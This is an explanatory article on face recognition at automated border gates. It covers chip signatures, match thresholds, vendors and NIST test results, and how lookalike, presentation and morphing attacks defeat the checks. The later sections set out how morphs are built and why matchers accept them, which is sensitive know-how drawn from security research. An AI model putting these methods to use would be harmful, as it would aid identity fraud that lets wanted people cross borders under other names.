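# Commercial face recognition at automated border gates and its vulnerability to attack

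## How does an automated border gate check a traveller's face?

An automated border control (ABC) gate, also called an eGate, is a self-service barrier that checks a travel document and its holder's face before opening. Most are in airports. The traveller lays a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. Software compares the live picture with the photo stored in the passport's chip, and the doors open if the two are similar enough and no other check has failed. A border officer supervises from a monitoring station and takes over when something goes wrong. The recognition software is often a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) system, a finished product that a gate builder buys from a vendor such as Cognitec or Neurotechnology.

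Border agencies adopted these gates because passenger numbers were growing and an officer at a desk has only seconds to judge a passport and the person holding it. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), which the European Union's border agency drew up with officials from ten European countries, give a detailed public account of the design. The guidelines are not binding, and gates differ from country to country. Some gates carry out every check in one enclosure. Others check the document at an outer door and the face between the outer and inner doors, and a few divide the checks between a kiosk and a separate barrier. The checks are much the same in each layout.

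### From the passport reader to the doors

The reader first photographs the passport's data page in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light. It reads the machine-readable text at the foot of the page, tests the check digits, and looks for signs of tampering, such as traces of glue that glow under ultraviolet. The passport's contactless chip is locked, and in the older of two access protocols the reader computes the key from the same text. The newer protocol, PACE, becomes mandatory for issuing states on 1 January 2027, according to Identity Week's *Deprecation of Basic Access Control (BAC)*. Both protocols control who may read the chip but do not establish whether its contents are true.

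Every chip holds a copy of the printed text and a photo of the holder's face, and EU passports issued since June 2009 also hold two fingerprints. The gate checks the traveller against the face photo, which is called the reference image. Recognition software works on templates, compact numerical summaries of a face, but each manufacturer's template format is incompatible with the others. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2005), a draft of the passport standard from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, therefore specified a fairly high-resolution portrait rather than a template. Any vendor's product can process the portrait, so each country can choose its own recognition system.

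The gate then checks the digital signature on the chip's contents and photographs the traveller. Frontex recommends a camera that can photograph people between 140 and 200 cm tall, captures at least ten frames a second, and records at least 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes. Software finds the face in the frame, crops it, turns it upright and, in most designs, discards poor shots. The recognition software compares the resulting image, called the probe image, with the reference image and returns a comparison score, which measures how alike the two faces are. A score above a preset threshold counts as a match. Each attempt should take no more than a second, and the gate keeps capturing and comparing images until it gets a match or runs out of time.

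Database queries usually run alongside these checks, because they rely on the passport's printed text, which the document reader obtains first. Donida Labati, Genovese and colleagues, in *Emerging Biometric Technologies for Automated Border Control Gates*, list databases of visas, registered travellers, people under surveillance, and past entries and exits. The queries concern the person named in the passport, so a clean result does not clear someone else who is carrying it.

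Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reported that authorities were switching off the EU's Entry/Exit System, the register of visitors from outside the Union, when passenger numbers overwhelmed it, and that they could not collect passengers' biometrics while it was off.

If every check succeeds, the doors open. If the face comparison or document check fails, the traveller goes to an officer for a manual check. The officer at the monitoring station should see the overall result and both photos, one from the chip and one from the camera. This is because border guards need the results of automated checks to make their decisions, according to an EU recital published by EU Monitor.

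British gates are about to depart from this sequence. According to Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK’s new contactless e-gates* (2026), they will become passport-free by early 2027. Burt (2026), in *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*, reported in October that the first passport-free gates were live at East Midlands Airport. A gate that doesn't read the passport's chip still needs a reference image. If that image is a stored copy of the passport photo, it will have any faults the original has.

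### What the signature proves

When a state issues a passport, it computes a hash of each block of data on the chip, including the photo. A hash is a short digest that changes if the data change at all. The passport authority puts the hashes in a security file and signs it with a private key. The country's root authority signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key is genuine.

The gate checks the photo using a procedure called passive authentication. It recomputes the hash of the photo it has just read and compares it with the hash in the security file. It verifies the signature on the file, then the signature on the certificate, then the certificate's dates. It should also check whether the issuing country has revoked the certificate, although Frontex found revocation lists so hard to obtain that being unable to check should not count as a failure.

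If a forger swaps the photo on a passport chip, the new photo no longer matches the stored hash. The forger can compute new hashes and sign them with a home-made key, and Frontex notes that researchers who claim to have faked an official passport have often done this. A gate will reject the chip if it tries to trace the certificate back to a trusted national root, so the forgery works only on readers that skip this check.

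ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements* states that a successful check confirms that the data were "saved by the proper authority" and that nobody has tampered with them. The check can't detect an exact copy of a chip, because the copy carries the same valid signature. Some passports also support active or chip authentication, which lets the gate tell an original chip from a clone. However, a clone carries the same photo as the original, so it helps only someone who can already pass for the person in the photo.

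*ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) says that today's supercomputers cannot break passport cryptography in a practical amount of time, but warns that passive authentication is the passport protocol most exposed to future quantum computers.

The signature shows only that the issuing state put the photo's data on the chip, not that the face in the photo belongs to the holder and to nobody else. If the passport office accepted a bad photo, the state signed it, and the signature will keep verifying for as long as the passport is valid, which can be ten years.

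### The threshold and its two errors

Face comparison never gives a plain yes or no. Two pictures of one person differ in lighting, pose and age, and two strangers may happen to look alike, so the scores for same-person pairs and different-person pairs overlap. Wherever the operator puts the threshold, some comparisons fall on the wrong side. Two rates describe the damage:

- False match rate (FMR) = comparisons between different people that score above the threshold ÷ all comparisons between different people.
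- False non-match rate (FNMR) = comparisons of the same person that fail to exceed the threshold ÷ all comparisons of the same person.

Border documents generally speak of false accept and false reject rates instead. Suppose an invented product scores pairs from 0 to 100, and a tester runs it on 10,000 pairs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person:

| Threshold | False matches in 10,000 | FMR | False non-matches in 1,000 | FNMR |
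|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 60 | 10 | 0.1% | 30 | 3% |
| 70 | 1 | 0.01% | 90 | 9% |

All three rows use the same software. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more honest travellers. Only better software or better photos can improve both columns at once.

Frontex's guidelines for European gates set a maximum FMR of 0.1% and a maximum FNMR of 5% at the same threshold. The invented product would meet both limits only at the setting of 60. The FMR limit is a "shall", Frontex's term for an absolute requirement, while the FNMR limit is a "should not", which lets an agency exceed it for good reasons. Even the "shall" is only advice to national governments, because the guidelines as a whole are non-binding.

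Frontex also advises agencies not to rely on the vendor's figures or default settings alone. It recommends an independent laboratory test, followed by measurements at the working gate. For the gate measurements, the system keeps the chip photos of the last ten passports in a temporary, anonymous list and compares each new traveller's live picture with all of them. The photos are of different people, so any match is false. Frontex wants at least 30,000 such comparisons for an estimate, which takes about 3,000 travellers. At an FMR of exactly 0.1%, they would produce about 30 false matches, and with so few, chance alone could shift the estimate by about a fifth.

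Little is known about how many agencies do this or what they find. Donida Labati and colleagues note that operators rarely publish real error rates and that the false accept rate is hard to assess at a working gate.

At an FMR of 0.1%, about one in 1,000 impostors gets through, provided each presents a randomly chosen stranger's passport and makes a single attempt. According to the glossary in the Frontex guidelines, the rate "normally assumes passive impostor attempts". The attempts in the ten-passport method are passive because the people in the sample are ordinary passengers, none of whom is trying to look like anyone else. Many of the pairs will differ in sex or by decades in age, whereas a real impostor would be unlikely to choose a passport at random.

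An impostor can improve their odds with a little preparation. Suppose they compare their own face with 1,000 strangers' photos beforehand, using software similar to the gate's. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the chance of finding at least one usable photo is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The gate's FMR is still 0.1%, but the attacker has already ruled out photos that don't match. Repeated captures at the gate also help an impostor, though less than the number of attempts would suggest, because successive pictures of one face tend to score alike.

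The FNMR affects security as well as queues. If a million honest travellers and, purely for illustration, 100 random impostors used gates operating at the two Frontex limits, the gates would refer about 50,000 honest people and practically all of the impostors to officers. Roughly one referral in 500 would be an impostor, and an officer who has just cleared several hundred false alarms may not expect the next case to be different. The estimate of 50,000 is on the low side because the false reject rate normally leaves out travellers whose faces the camera failed to capture.

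### Three routes of attack

An attacker who cannot forge the signature has to use a genuine, state-issued passport, so the remaining points of attack are the traveller, the camera and the photo.

The simplest approach is to use a lookalike's passport. The passport is genuine and unaltered, so it passes every document check, and the attacker relies on natural resemblance to push the score over the threshold. Border officers face the same problem, and Frontex named lookalikes among the pressures that had put manual control under review. The attacker's main difficulty is finding a passport to borrow, buy or steal whose owner looks similar enough.

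An attacker who does not naturally resemble the person in the reference image can use a mask, a printed photo, a screen or a disguise to bring the probe image recorded by the camera closer to it. Specialists call this a presentation attack. Frontex recommends that gates include some way of detecting fakes but does not specify which sensors or software to use. The attacker also has to act in a supervised hall, possibly in front of surveillance cameras. *Automated Border Control Systems*, by Donida Labati, Genovese and colleagues, notes that data about impostors at eGates are not public, so nobody outside the agencies can say how often people try.

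Attackers corrupt the reference image months or years earlier, at the passport office. Some countries let applicants bring their own photo, so an accomplice with a clean record can submit a morph, a single face image blended from photos of two people. The morph resembles the accomplice closely enough for the clerk to accept it, and the state signs the picture and issues a regular passport. When the second person presents the passport at a gate, the hash matches, the certificate is valid and the database query returns the accomplice's clean record. The camera captures a real, undisguised face, so the outcome depends on the comparison score. The FMR doesn't show how likely a morph is to pass, because the agency measured that rate on photos that each showed one person, not on blends of two.

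Better equipment at the gate does not fix problems at the passport office, which may be in another country. CEN, the European standards body, also treats the two separately in its technical specification on biometrics at borders (2025), which explicitly excludes the enrolment of applicants for passports and identity cards.

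## What do Cognitec, Neurotechnology and other vendors supply to border control?

The company that develops a gate's face recognition software often doesn't build the gate. A developer supplies the matching algorithm, which produces a score for how similar two faces are. An integrator combines the algorithm with cameras, passport readers and doors. A border agency operates the gates and sets the threshold, which is the minimum score needed for the doors to open. Some suppliers are both developer and integrator. Cognitec and Neurotechnology are mainly developers, although Cognitec also makes camera units.

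### Who decides what

Germany's EasyPASS gates are a good example of this division of work, and the people who ran the pilot published the details. The pilot opened at Frankfurt Airport in August 2009 with four gates. In *EasyPASS*, Nuppeney, Breitenstein and Niesing (2010) report that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) designed the system, the Federal Police wrote the requirements and operated the gates, and secunet, a German IT security company, was the integrator. Cognitec, NEC and L-1 Identity Solutions supplied matching algorithms. Each gate used one of the three as its main algorithm, and the other two scored the same travellers for comparison. Nuppeney and colleagues do not say which algorithm was the main one at each gate.

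BSI wanted interchangeable parts. Nuppeney and Breitenstein, in a paper also titled *EasyPASS*, explain that the software platform puts each algorithm behind a standard interface, so the integrator can replace it without rebuilding the gate. Other integrators work similarly. Mühlbauer Group's *Smart Seamless Travel Corridor* (2024) describes a walk-through border check that can use any face matching algorithm that is fast enough and accurate in the evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute.

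Vendors usually recommend a threshold for their algorithm, but the recommended thresholds did not suit the gates at Frankfurt. The project team collected passport photos and live pictures from about 9,000 consenting passengers, then compared later travellers with other people's images in that database. The scores let them calculate the FMR and FNMR that each threshold would produce with real passport photos and the gate's own camera. They advised other operators to start with a threshold they assume is strict, collect scores, and then adjust the threshold to reach the FMR they require. About 25,000 people used the gates in the first five months, and the FNMR was about 5% at an FMR of 0.1%.

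How low the FMR should be is a policy decision. In *Australian SmartGate* (2016), Wayman, a biometrics researcher giving an unofficial view of Australia's gates, argues that nobody can calculate the best threshold, because agencies don't know what share of travellers are impostors or how the harm of admitting one compares with the harm of delaying an honest passenger. Wayman instead proposes setting the threshold to meet a "political requirement" for the FMR, then reducing the FNMR by improving how travellers use the gate. Wayman also says the FNMR depends only weakly on the threshold. Where that holds, an agency can make a gate considerably stricter without turning away many more honest travellers.

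The integrator also affects security by choosing the camera, the lighting, which pictures go to the matcher and how many tries a traveller gets. An agency can keep control of these details by writing them into its specification. Germany does this through a BSI technical guideline that sets out the EasyPASS face comparison workflow (Nuppeney, 2014, *Automated Border Control*).

None of these parties controls the photo in the passport, unless the traveller's passport happens to come from the same government.

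### Cognitec

A team of face recognition specialists founded Cognitec in Dresden in 2002. SALTO Systems, a Spanish access control company, says the team had been working on the algorithms behind Cognitec's FaceVACS products since 1995. SALTO bought Cognitec in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Salto acquires Cognitec to build face biometrics into access control portfolio*. Cognitec sells FaceVACS as a software development kit (SDK), a set of program libraries that other companies build into their own equipment. It also sells FaceVACS-Entry, a camera unit that adjusts to a traveller's height, takes a portrait and compares it with a reference image.

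Cognitec's border work began with SmartGate in Australia. In the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, Cognitec dates the contract to 2002 and calls SmartGate the world's first eGate. Clarke (2003), an Australian privacy consultant and critic of the project, identified the product in the Sydney pilot as Cognitec's FaceVACS-SDK and named a separate integrator, the small Australian company Biometix, as the firm adapting it.

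The software was weak by current standards. Wayman reports that in a March 2003 trial with one stored photo per person, it rejected 12.4% of genuine users at an FMR of 1%. The pilot with 3,900 Qantas aircrew reduced the FNMR to about 2% by storing five photos of each person, re-enrolling people the system had trouble recognising, and carefully controlling the light at a single installation. Wayman thought at the time that this could not be scaled up. According to Clarke, two visiting delegates also swapped passports and walked through.

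SmartGate opened to the public in 2007. Wayman's account links Cognitec to the 2003 trial but does not name the matcher used in the later public gates, so the evidence of Cognitec's involvement covers only the trials.

After the Frankfurt pilot, the German government awarded the national EasyPASS contract in July 2013 to secunet and Bundesdruckerei, which had supplied the pilot's document readers. Cognitec was to provide the gates' face recognition hardware and software, according to Biometric Update's August 2013 report *Bundesdruckerei, secunet and Cognitec to set up facial recognition eGates in Germany*. The camera unit sat in the exit door and moved up and down to photograph people between 120 and 220 cm tall. In March 2014 the new gates handled more than 60,000 transactions, but Nuppeney described the overall rejection rate as still too high. The target was a rejection rate below 10%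 for all causes and below 5% for face comparison, with a false match rate of 0.1% or less.

Cognitec's software may no longer do the matching in Germany's EasyPASS gates. Paravision, a developer in San Francisco, says the more than 250 EasyPASS gates that secunet has installed use its face recognition. Its undated announcement does not mention Cognitec or a changeover. ABI Research's *Automated Border Control Market*, a market analysis with estimates for 2022, still lists biometric units from Cognitec in EasyPASS. Both accounts could be correct if secunet replaced the matcher and kept the cameras, or if the change came after 2022. Either way, a test of Cognitec's software may not apply to a German gate in 2026.

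Cognitec also supplied gates at Venice Airport with its partner N-Aitec. The airport company started with two in 2015 and had eight by July 2017, according to Silicon Trust's *Face recognition for automated border control at Venice airport* (2017). Cognitec claims more than 400 eGates in Europe and Asia in its anniversary account. For comparison, ABI Research estimated 2,609 automated border control installations worldwide in 2022, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of an installation.

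Cognitec's newer border contracts are largely for equipment outside the gates. In July 2021 the German Federal Police ordered more than 1,700 of its devices for the EU's Entry/Exit System, many of them to hang on the glass of officers' booths. *Face biometrics cameras from Cognitec arriving soon at Australian airports* (Biometric Update, October 2025) reports a later Australian order for 250 FaceVACS-Entry cameras. *Cognitec Supplies Biometric Camera Devices and Related Services to Home Affairs* (World Border Security Congress) reports that these are for the "border primary lines" and does not describe them as part of SmartGate. At a staffed desk, an officer can look at the traveller while the software compares the photos, so a false match does not automatically let the traveller through.

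### Neurotechnology

Neurotechnology is a developer that gave Lithuania as its country of registration for NIST's *Neurotechnology+0106* (2026), a fingerprint test. Its VeriLook software recognises faces and VeriFinger recognises fingerprints. The MegaMatcher range combines face, fingerprint, iris, voice and palmprint recognition. Customers can buy it as an SDK or as a complete identification system that searches a national database for people who have enrolled twice. Neurotechnology's *FATE MORPH* describes a detector for morphed photos that the company has sent to NIST.

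Neurotechnology's one clearly documented eGate project is in Spain. According to its *Border control applications*, the integrator Indra installed gates at Madrid-Barajas and Barcelona-El Prat airports that use MegaMatcher, VeriFinger and VeriLook. Neurotechnology says customers approve the wording of such case studies. A BSI list of European gates in Nuppeney (2012) dates the Spanish system to 2010 and confirms that it used both faces and fingerprints, but does not name Neurotechnology. A traveller with a lookalike's passport, or their own passport with a morphed photo, would also have faced a fingerprint check, so results for VeriLook alone cannot show how easy it was to get through those gates.

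It is unclear whether the 2010 installation still runs or which software version it uses. ABI Research credits the French company Thales with 120 eGates in Spain, so Indra's gates are at most part of the Spanish system.

The other border projects Neurotechnology cites do not involve eGates. Immigration departments in six Caribbean countries use a MegaMatcher-based system for border control, national security and passport issuance. In Sri Lanka, the integrator Cenmetrix built a fingerprint system that has been working since 2012. The government uses it with a passport scanner to register citizens employed abroad and to catch fraudulent passports. Neurotechnology's biggest projects are in national identity, including one in India that the company says checks a database of 1.3 billion people for duplicates. Experience on that scale is relevant to a passport office looking for applicants with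 two identities, but comparing one traveller with one photo is a different task.

### Their competitors, and the new British gates

Cognitec and Neurotechnology share the market with companies that sell entire border systems. ABI Research lists 120 Thales eGates in France, in addition to those in Spain. IDEMIA Public Security (2025) supplies a border system to the Australian Border Force, and Iceland's police and airport operator chose the company in 2020 to prepare for the Entry/Exit System. secunet is primarily an integrator. It says that, besides the German gates, it has supplied 25 at Vienna Airport, which have been in service since the end of 2017.

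Vision-Box, now part of the travel technology company Amadeus, has supplied Australia's departure SmartGates since 2015. Under a new contract, Amadeus will refresh the gates at ten airports and replace their matching software with its own Visiontec face recognition, according to World Border Security Congress' *Amadeus extends engagement with Australian Department of Home Affairs for Departure SmartGates*. The 2002 SmartGate pilot was built on a Cognitec SDK, but the present gates come from an unrelated supplier, so statements in old papers that SmartGate uses Cognitec are out of date.

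Amadeus also supplies Britain's passport-free gates, as Burt reported. Manchester Airport tested the design in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Manchester Airport expands Amadeus biometrics to passenger routing*. Under a separate contract with the British government, Thales is responsible for designing, building, supporting and maintaining eGates in the UK and at British controls in Europe, according to the Home Office's *Future eGates Contract Award* (2025). It is unclear how the Amadeus gates fit with that contract. Outsiders also cannot tell from the supplier's name which matcher a gate runs, in which version, or at what threshold.

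### How accurate is their software on ordinary photos?

NIST runs an ongoing test of one-to-one face comparison, the kind a gate performs. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same large sets of photos, including some from US visa applications and border crossings. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a fixed FMR and then measures the FNMR, for which lower is better.

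Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* presents the company's interpretation of NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. The company's current algorithm is neurotechnology-021. The medians cover one algorithm per developer.

| Photos compared | Fixed FMR | Neurotechnology FNMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo with border photo | 0.0001% | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one photo | 0.0001% | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
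| Two border photos | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 0.001% | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |
| Two police mugshots | 0.001% | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |

The first row is the closest to a passport check because it compares a good-quality portrait with a live webcam picture. Neurotechnology's algorithm rejected about two genuine pairs in 1,000 while accepting one false pair in a million. Frontex allows gates a false match rate a thousand times higher. In March 2023, the company's software rejected 2.7 genuine pairs in 1,000 on the same comparison, so it has improved and is now not far behind the leader.

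However, an operator aimed the camera for the border photos, whereas travellers at an eGate position themselves. The kiosk photos are a closer match in this respect. Many show the face from above, some cut off part of it, and others include more than one face. Neurotechnology's FNMR on the kiosk photos was about 20 times the figure in the first row, despite the looser FMR, and even the best algorithm rejected more than 3% of genuine pairs. A well-designed gate with good lighting and a height-adjusting camera should do better than a poor kiosk, but the difference between the rows shows how much a gate's accuracy depends on the integrator.

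The latest entry listed in Cognitec's *Independent Vendor Tests*, cognitec-005, is older and appeared in NIST's results of December 2023. The company reports a significant improvement over its earlier entries in most of the tests and little variation in false matches between demographic groups. It gives no error rates and refers readers to NIST for the full results, so its account can't be used for a numerical comparison with Neurotechnology. In November 2018, Cognitec placed in the top ten for visa photos among 100 algorithms from 57 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec upgrades product portfolio with new face matching algorithm*.

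NIST makes these tests somewhat harder by pairing men with men and women with women, but neither the results nor a gate's own false match rate covers morphs.

### Why a tested SDK is not the same as a gate

Researchers studying attacks on border gates often test Cognitec's or Neurotechnology's software, probably because both companies license it as a software development kit (SDK). A university can install the SDK on its own computers, run thousands of photo pairs through it, read the exact score for each pair and try different thresholds. A working gate, by contrast, belongs to a border agency, sits in a secure area and shows a traveller only whether the doors opened. Published studies therefore test the products researchers could obtain, and how often a product appears in them doesn't show how many gates use it.

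A test of an SDK shows how one version of an algorithm scores particular pairs of images, so the result can apply to a gate only if the gate runs the same version. Versions are hard to match even between NIST's results and a vendor's catalogue, because the number in a name like cognitec-005 is not a product version. Under NIST's published naming rules, it counts the libraries a company has submitted for that test. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a 2019 report on one-to-many searches, describes the entries as prototypes from the developers' laboratories. Some become products. Cognitec built the B12 algorithm it had submitted into its commercial range, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. Without such a statement from the vendor, an outsider cannot link an entry to a product, and linking a product to a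 particular gate requires information from the integrator or the agency.

A laboratory test and a border gate can run the same software with different settings. A researcher who uses the vendor's recommended threshold may be testing a stricter or looser system than one an agency has calibrated with its own travellers, as Frankfurt's experience suggests. A laboratory test with one probe image per person also leaves out the extra chances an attacker gets when a gate captures several images.

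Other differences make the gate harder to attack. An attacker there also has to get past the document checks, the supervising officer and sometimes a fingerprint reader. Cognitec says its camera unit has a sensor that distinguishes real faces from masks and printed images. An SDK test on stored photos would not test this sensor, and the sensor would not help against a morphed photo in the passport.

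## How can one passport photo match two people?

A morph blends two people's faces into one photo, which can resemble each of them closely enough to pass a check. The passport office compares the photo with the applicant, and months or years later a border gate compares it with whoever is carrying the passport, so neither check compares it with both people. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack to researchers with a story about a wanted man who wants to take a flight.

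### From the application to the gate

A wanted person and an accomplice with a clean record blend their faces into a single photo, called a morph. The accomplice uses it to apply for a passport, an official sees a good likeness, and the state issues a passport with the morph on both the data page and the chip. The accomplice then gives the passport to the wanted person, who travels as the accomplice.

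*Face Morphing*, a page by the University of Bologna group that first demonstrated the attack, lists two conditions for success. The photo has to look very much like the accomplice applying for the passport, with no visible defects to make the official suspicious, and recognition software has to match it to both people. These conditions conflict to some extent, because making the photo more like the accomplice leaves less of the wanted person's face for the gate to match.

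The accomplice also needs a passport office that accepts photos from applicants. In most countries applicants hand in a printed photo, according to *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports that New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland also accepted digital photos for passport renewals, and that the United States accepted uploads for visitor visas. Uploading removes any trusted supervision of the picture. When a printed photo is submitted, scanning it loses fine detail that could have revealed the blending.

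Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. The applicant deceived the state, but the passport is real, so the document checks at the gate have nothing to find:

- The paper, printing and security features are authentic, and nobody has altered them.
- The photo on the data page agrees with the photo on the chip, because both are the same morph.
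- The digital signature is valid. It vouches only for what the issuing state stored, as ICAO explains, and the state stored a morph.
- A test for cloned chips succeeds because the chip is the original.
- Database queries return the accomplice's record, which is clean. The accomplice has no reason to report the passport stolen.

Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the border system then logs the crossing under the accomplice's name and has no record of the wanted person. Unless the gate also reads fingerprints, the face comparison is the only automated check that could expose the swap.

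No one knows how often people try this. Ngan and Grother say that traditional border and immigration work uncovered the cases known so far.

### How two photos become one

The older way of making a morph relies on landmarks, recognisable points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into three steps. First, software or a person marks the same landmarks on both faces. Warping then moves both faces' features to shared positions, and blending mixes their colours.

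Without warping, the result would look like a double exposure, with two sets of eyes that do not quite overlap. Most methods join the landmarks into a mesh of triangles, then stretch, rotate and shift each triangle until the two meshes coincide. Once the faces line up, this formula gives the colour of every pixel in the morph:

I_α(p) = (1 − α)·I₀(w₀(p)) + α·I₁(w₁(p))

Here I₀ and I₁ are the two original photos, and p is a position in the morph. The warping functions w₀ and w₁ give the matching position in each original. If p is the tip of the morph's nose, w₀(p) is the tip of the nose in the first photo and w₁(p) is the tip in the second. The formula averages the colours at those two places. The weight α, a number between 0 and 1, is the second person's share of the result.

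Suppose the corner of an eye is at position (100, 120) in the first photo and (110, 124) in the second, with brightness values of 180 and 140. With α = 0.5, the morph's eye corner is at (105, 122) and has a brightness of 160. With α = 0.3, it is at (103, 121.2) and has a brightness of 168, closer to the first photo. The morph is identical to the first photo at α = 0 and to the second at α = 1.

In this example the same weight controls both the position of the features and their colour. But Scherhag and colleagues describe separate weights for warping (position) and blending (colour), so a morph can have one person's proportions and a more even mixture of the two people's skin, shading and eye colour.

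In a landmark morph, a missing or slightly misplaced landmark keeps the two faces from overlapping properly, which leaves double edges or semi-transparent shadows that researchers call ghosts. The shadows often appear around the hair, ears and neck, where landmark detectors mark few points or none. These flaws are useful mainly to the official or to software designed to find morphs, and a face matcher may still give the photo a high score.

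### Why recognition software accepts a morph

Scherhag and colleagues use an unnamed commercial product to illustrate the problem. Its default threshold was 0.5, corresponding to an FMR of 0.1%, the maximum Frontex recommends. Photos of the two people scored only 0.03 against each other, so the software clearly distinguished them. When the researchers compared the morph with other photos of the same two people, the four scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, all well above the threshold. This single example does not show how often morphs succeed, but it shows that software can clearly distinguish two people and still match both of them to one picture.

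The software accepts the morph because its threshold must allow for ordinary differences between two photos of the same person. Scherhag and colleagues argue that modern systems are more vulnerable to attacks such as morphing because they can recognise people under varied conditions. The comparison measures only how much the photo resembles the person at the gate, not whether it also resembles somebody else.

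A modern recognition system converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as its template. MobileFaceNet, a small research system, uses 128 numbers, and ArcFace, a widely used research system, uses 512. Both scale every vector to the same length, so each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. Photos of one person should lie close together on that surface and far from photos of other people. The angle between two vectors measures how different the faces are. Its cosine can serve as the comparison score, which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at a right angle.

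Suppose a simplified system has a threshold of 0.5, and two people's vectors are 80° apart. The cosine of 80° is 0.17, so the system correctly rejects one person who presents the other's ordinary passport. A photo whose vector lay exactly midway between theirs would be 40° from each. The cosine of 40° is 0.77, so the photo would match both people.

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so the system accepts any face within 60° of the passport photo. Two people could be almost 120° apart and an ideal midpoint would still match them both. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reduce the limit to about 37° and reject the midpoint in the example, but it would also reject every honest traveller whose live picture is more than 37° from their passport photo.

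Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, define the midpoint formally. For faces with vectors z₁ and z₂, both of length 1, it is

z* = (z₁ + z₂) / ‖z₁ + z₂‖

The numerator adds the two vectors, and the denominator scales the sum back to length 1. If the original vectors are an angle θ apart, the midpoint's similarity to each is cos(θ/2). No other vector can score higher than this with both faces at once, which is why Kelly and colleagues call the midpoint the worst case.

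At a gate, the camera takes a new picture of the traveller, and the new picture's vector differs somewhat from that of the photo used in the morph. In the example, the midpoint is 40° from each original photo and the limit is 60°, so a new picture within 20° of the traveller's original photo is certain to match. A picture further away may still match, depending on the direction in which it differs.

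Real morphs only approximate the midpoint, because blending averages pixels, and the vector of an averaged picture is generally not the average of the two original vectors. Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, describe the ideal vector as "only a theoretical construct", because it is easy to calculate but difficult to turn back into a picture. An imperfect morph can still succeed. In the simplified system, a morph 50° from one person and 55° from the other would score 0.64 and 0.57, and both people would pass. If the morph were too close to the accomplice, at 25° and 65°, it would score 0.91 and 0.42, and the gate would reject the wanted person.

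NIST (2022) plots the scores of morphs alongside scores for the same person and for different people. Some morphs score above a threshold set for a false match rate of 0.01%, a tenth of Frontex's limit.

### Morphs from generative models

Generative models produce a new face instead of mixing the pixels of two photos. Researchers first used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks are trained together. One produces pictures and the other learns to distinguish them from real photos, and this feedback makes the pictures more realistic. A trained GAN generates each face from a short list of numbers called a latent code. To make a morph, software finds a code for each person, combines the two codes and generates a face from the result. This method doesn't require matching landmarks between the photos, so it avoids the double edges that misplaced landmarks cause.

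MorGAN, one of the earliest of these systems, produced pictures only 64 pixels wide, but a passport photo needs at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Its successors, built on a GAN called StyleGAN, reached 1,024 pixels. However, a realistic face halfway between two people's latent codes may not closely resemble either person. A further version, MIPGAN, therefore added a training objective that rewards likeness to both.

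Kelly and colleagues tested how close such pictures come to the worst case, using 506 pairs of faces and three research systems, each with its threshold set for an FMR below 0.1%. The figures are mated morph presentation match rates (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both people. The last column is for pictures generated to approach the midpoint in MobileFaceNet.

| Recognition system | Landmark morphs | GAN morphs (MIPGAN) | Exact midpoint, with no picture | Pictures approximating the midpoint |
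|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 97.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 66.3% | 100% | 61.1% |

The exact midpoint matched both people every time, as the geometry predicts for pairs that are not too far apart. Landmark and GAN morphs matched both less often, and much less often on two of the systems. The specially generated pictures matched both people every time against MobileFaceNet but did worse than ordinary morphs against the other systems. Each system arranges faces differently, so a midpoint in one is not necessarily a midpoint in another. This gives closed commercial products some protection, since an attacker usually cannot inspect their internal workings.

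Colbois and colleagues also found that pictures accepted by software may not convince a person. Their most effective pictures matched both people in more than 90% of cases against the system they were designed to attack, but the area around the face was so blurred that an official might notice. More realistic pictures succeeded in about 40% to 50% of cases. At the time of the study, landmark morphs were still typically the most effective against recognition software.

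Diffusion models have since reduced that advantage. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise added to photos. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description of what the picture should show. For a morph, that description combines the identities of two people.

*StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared diffusion morphs with older types on an automatic measure of sharpness. On one set of portraits, the diffusion morphs averaged 96.5 and genuine photos 95.7. Two kinds of landmark morph averaged 19.7 and 39.8, and two kinds of GAN morph averaged 58.4 and 30.1. Sharpness matters because online application systems increasingly check photo quality and may reject a blurred morph without recognising it as a morph. The improvement was mainly in how the pictures looked, since the diffusion morphs were about as effective as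 the older types against four research recognition systems.

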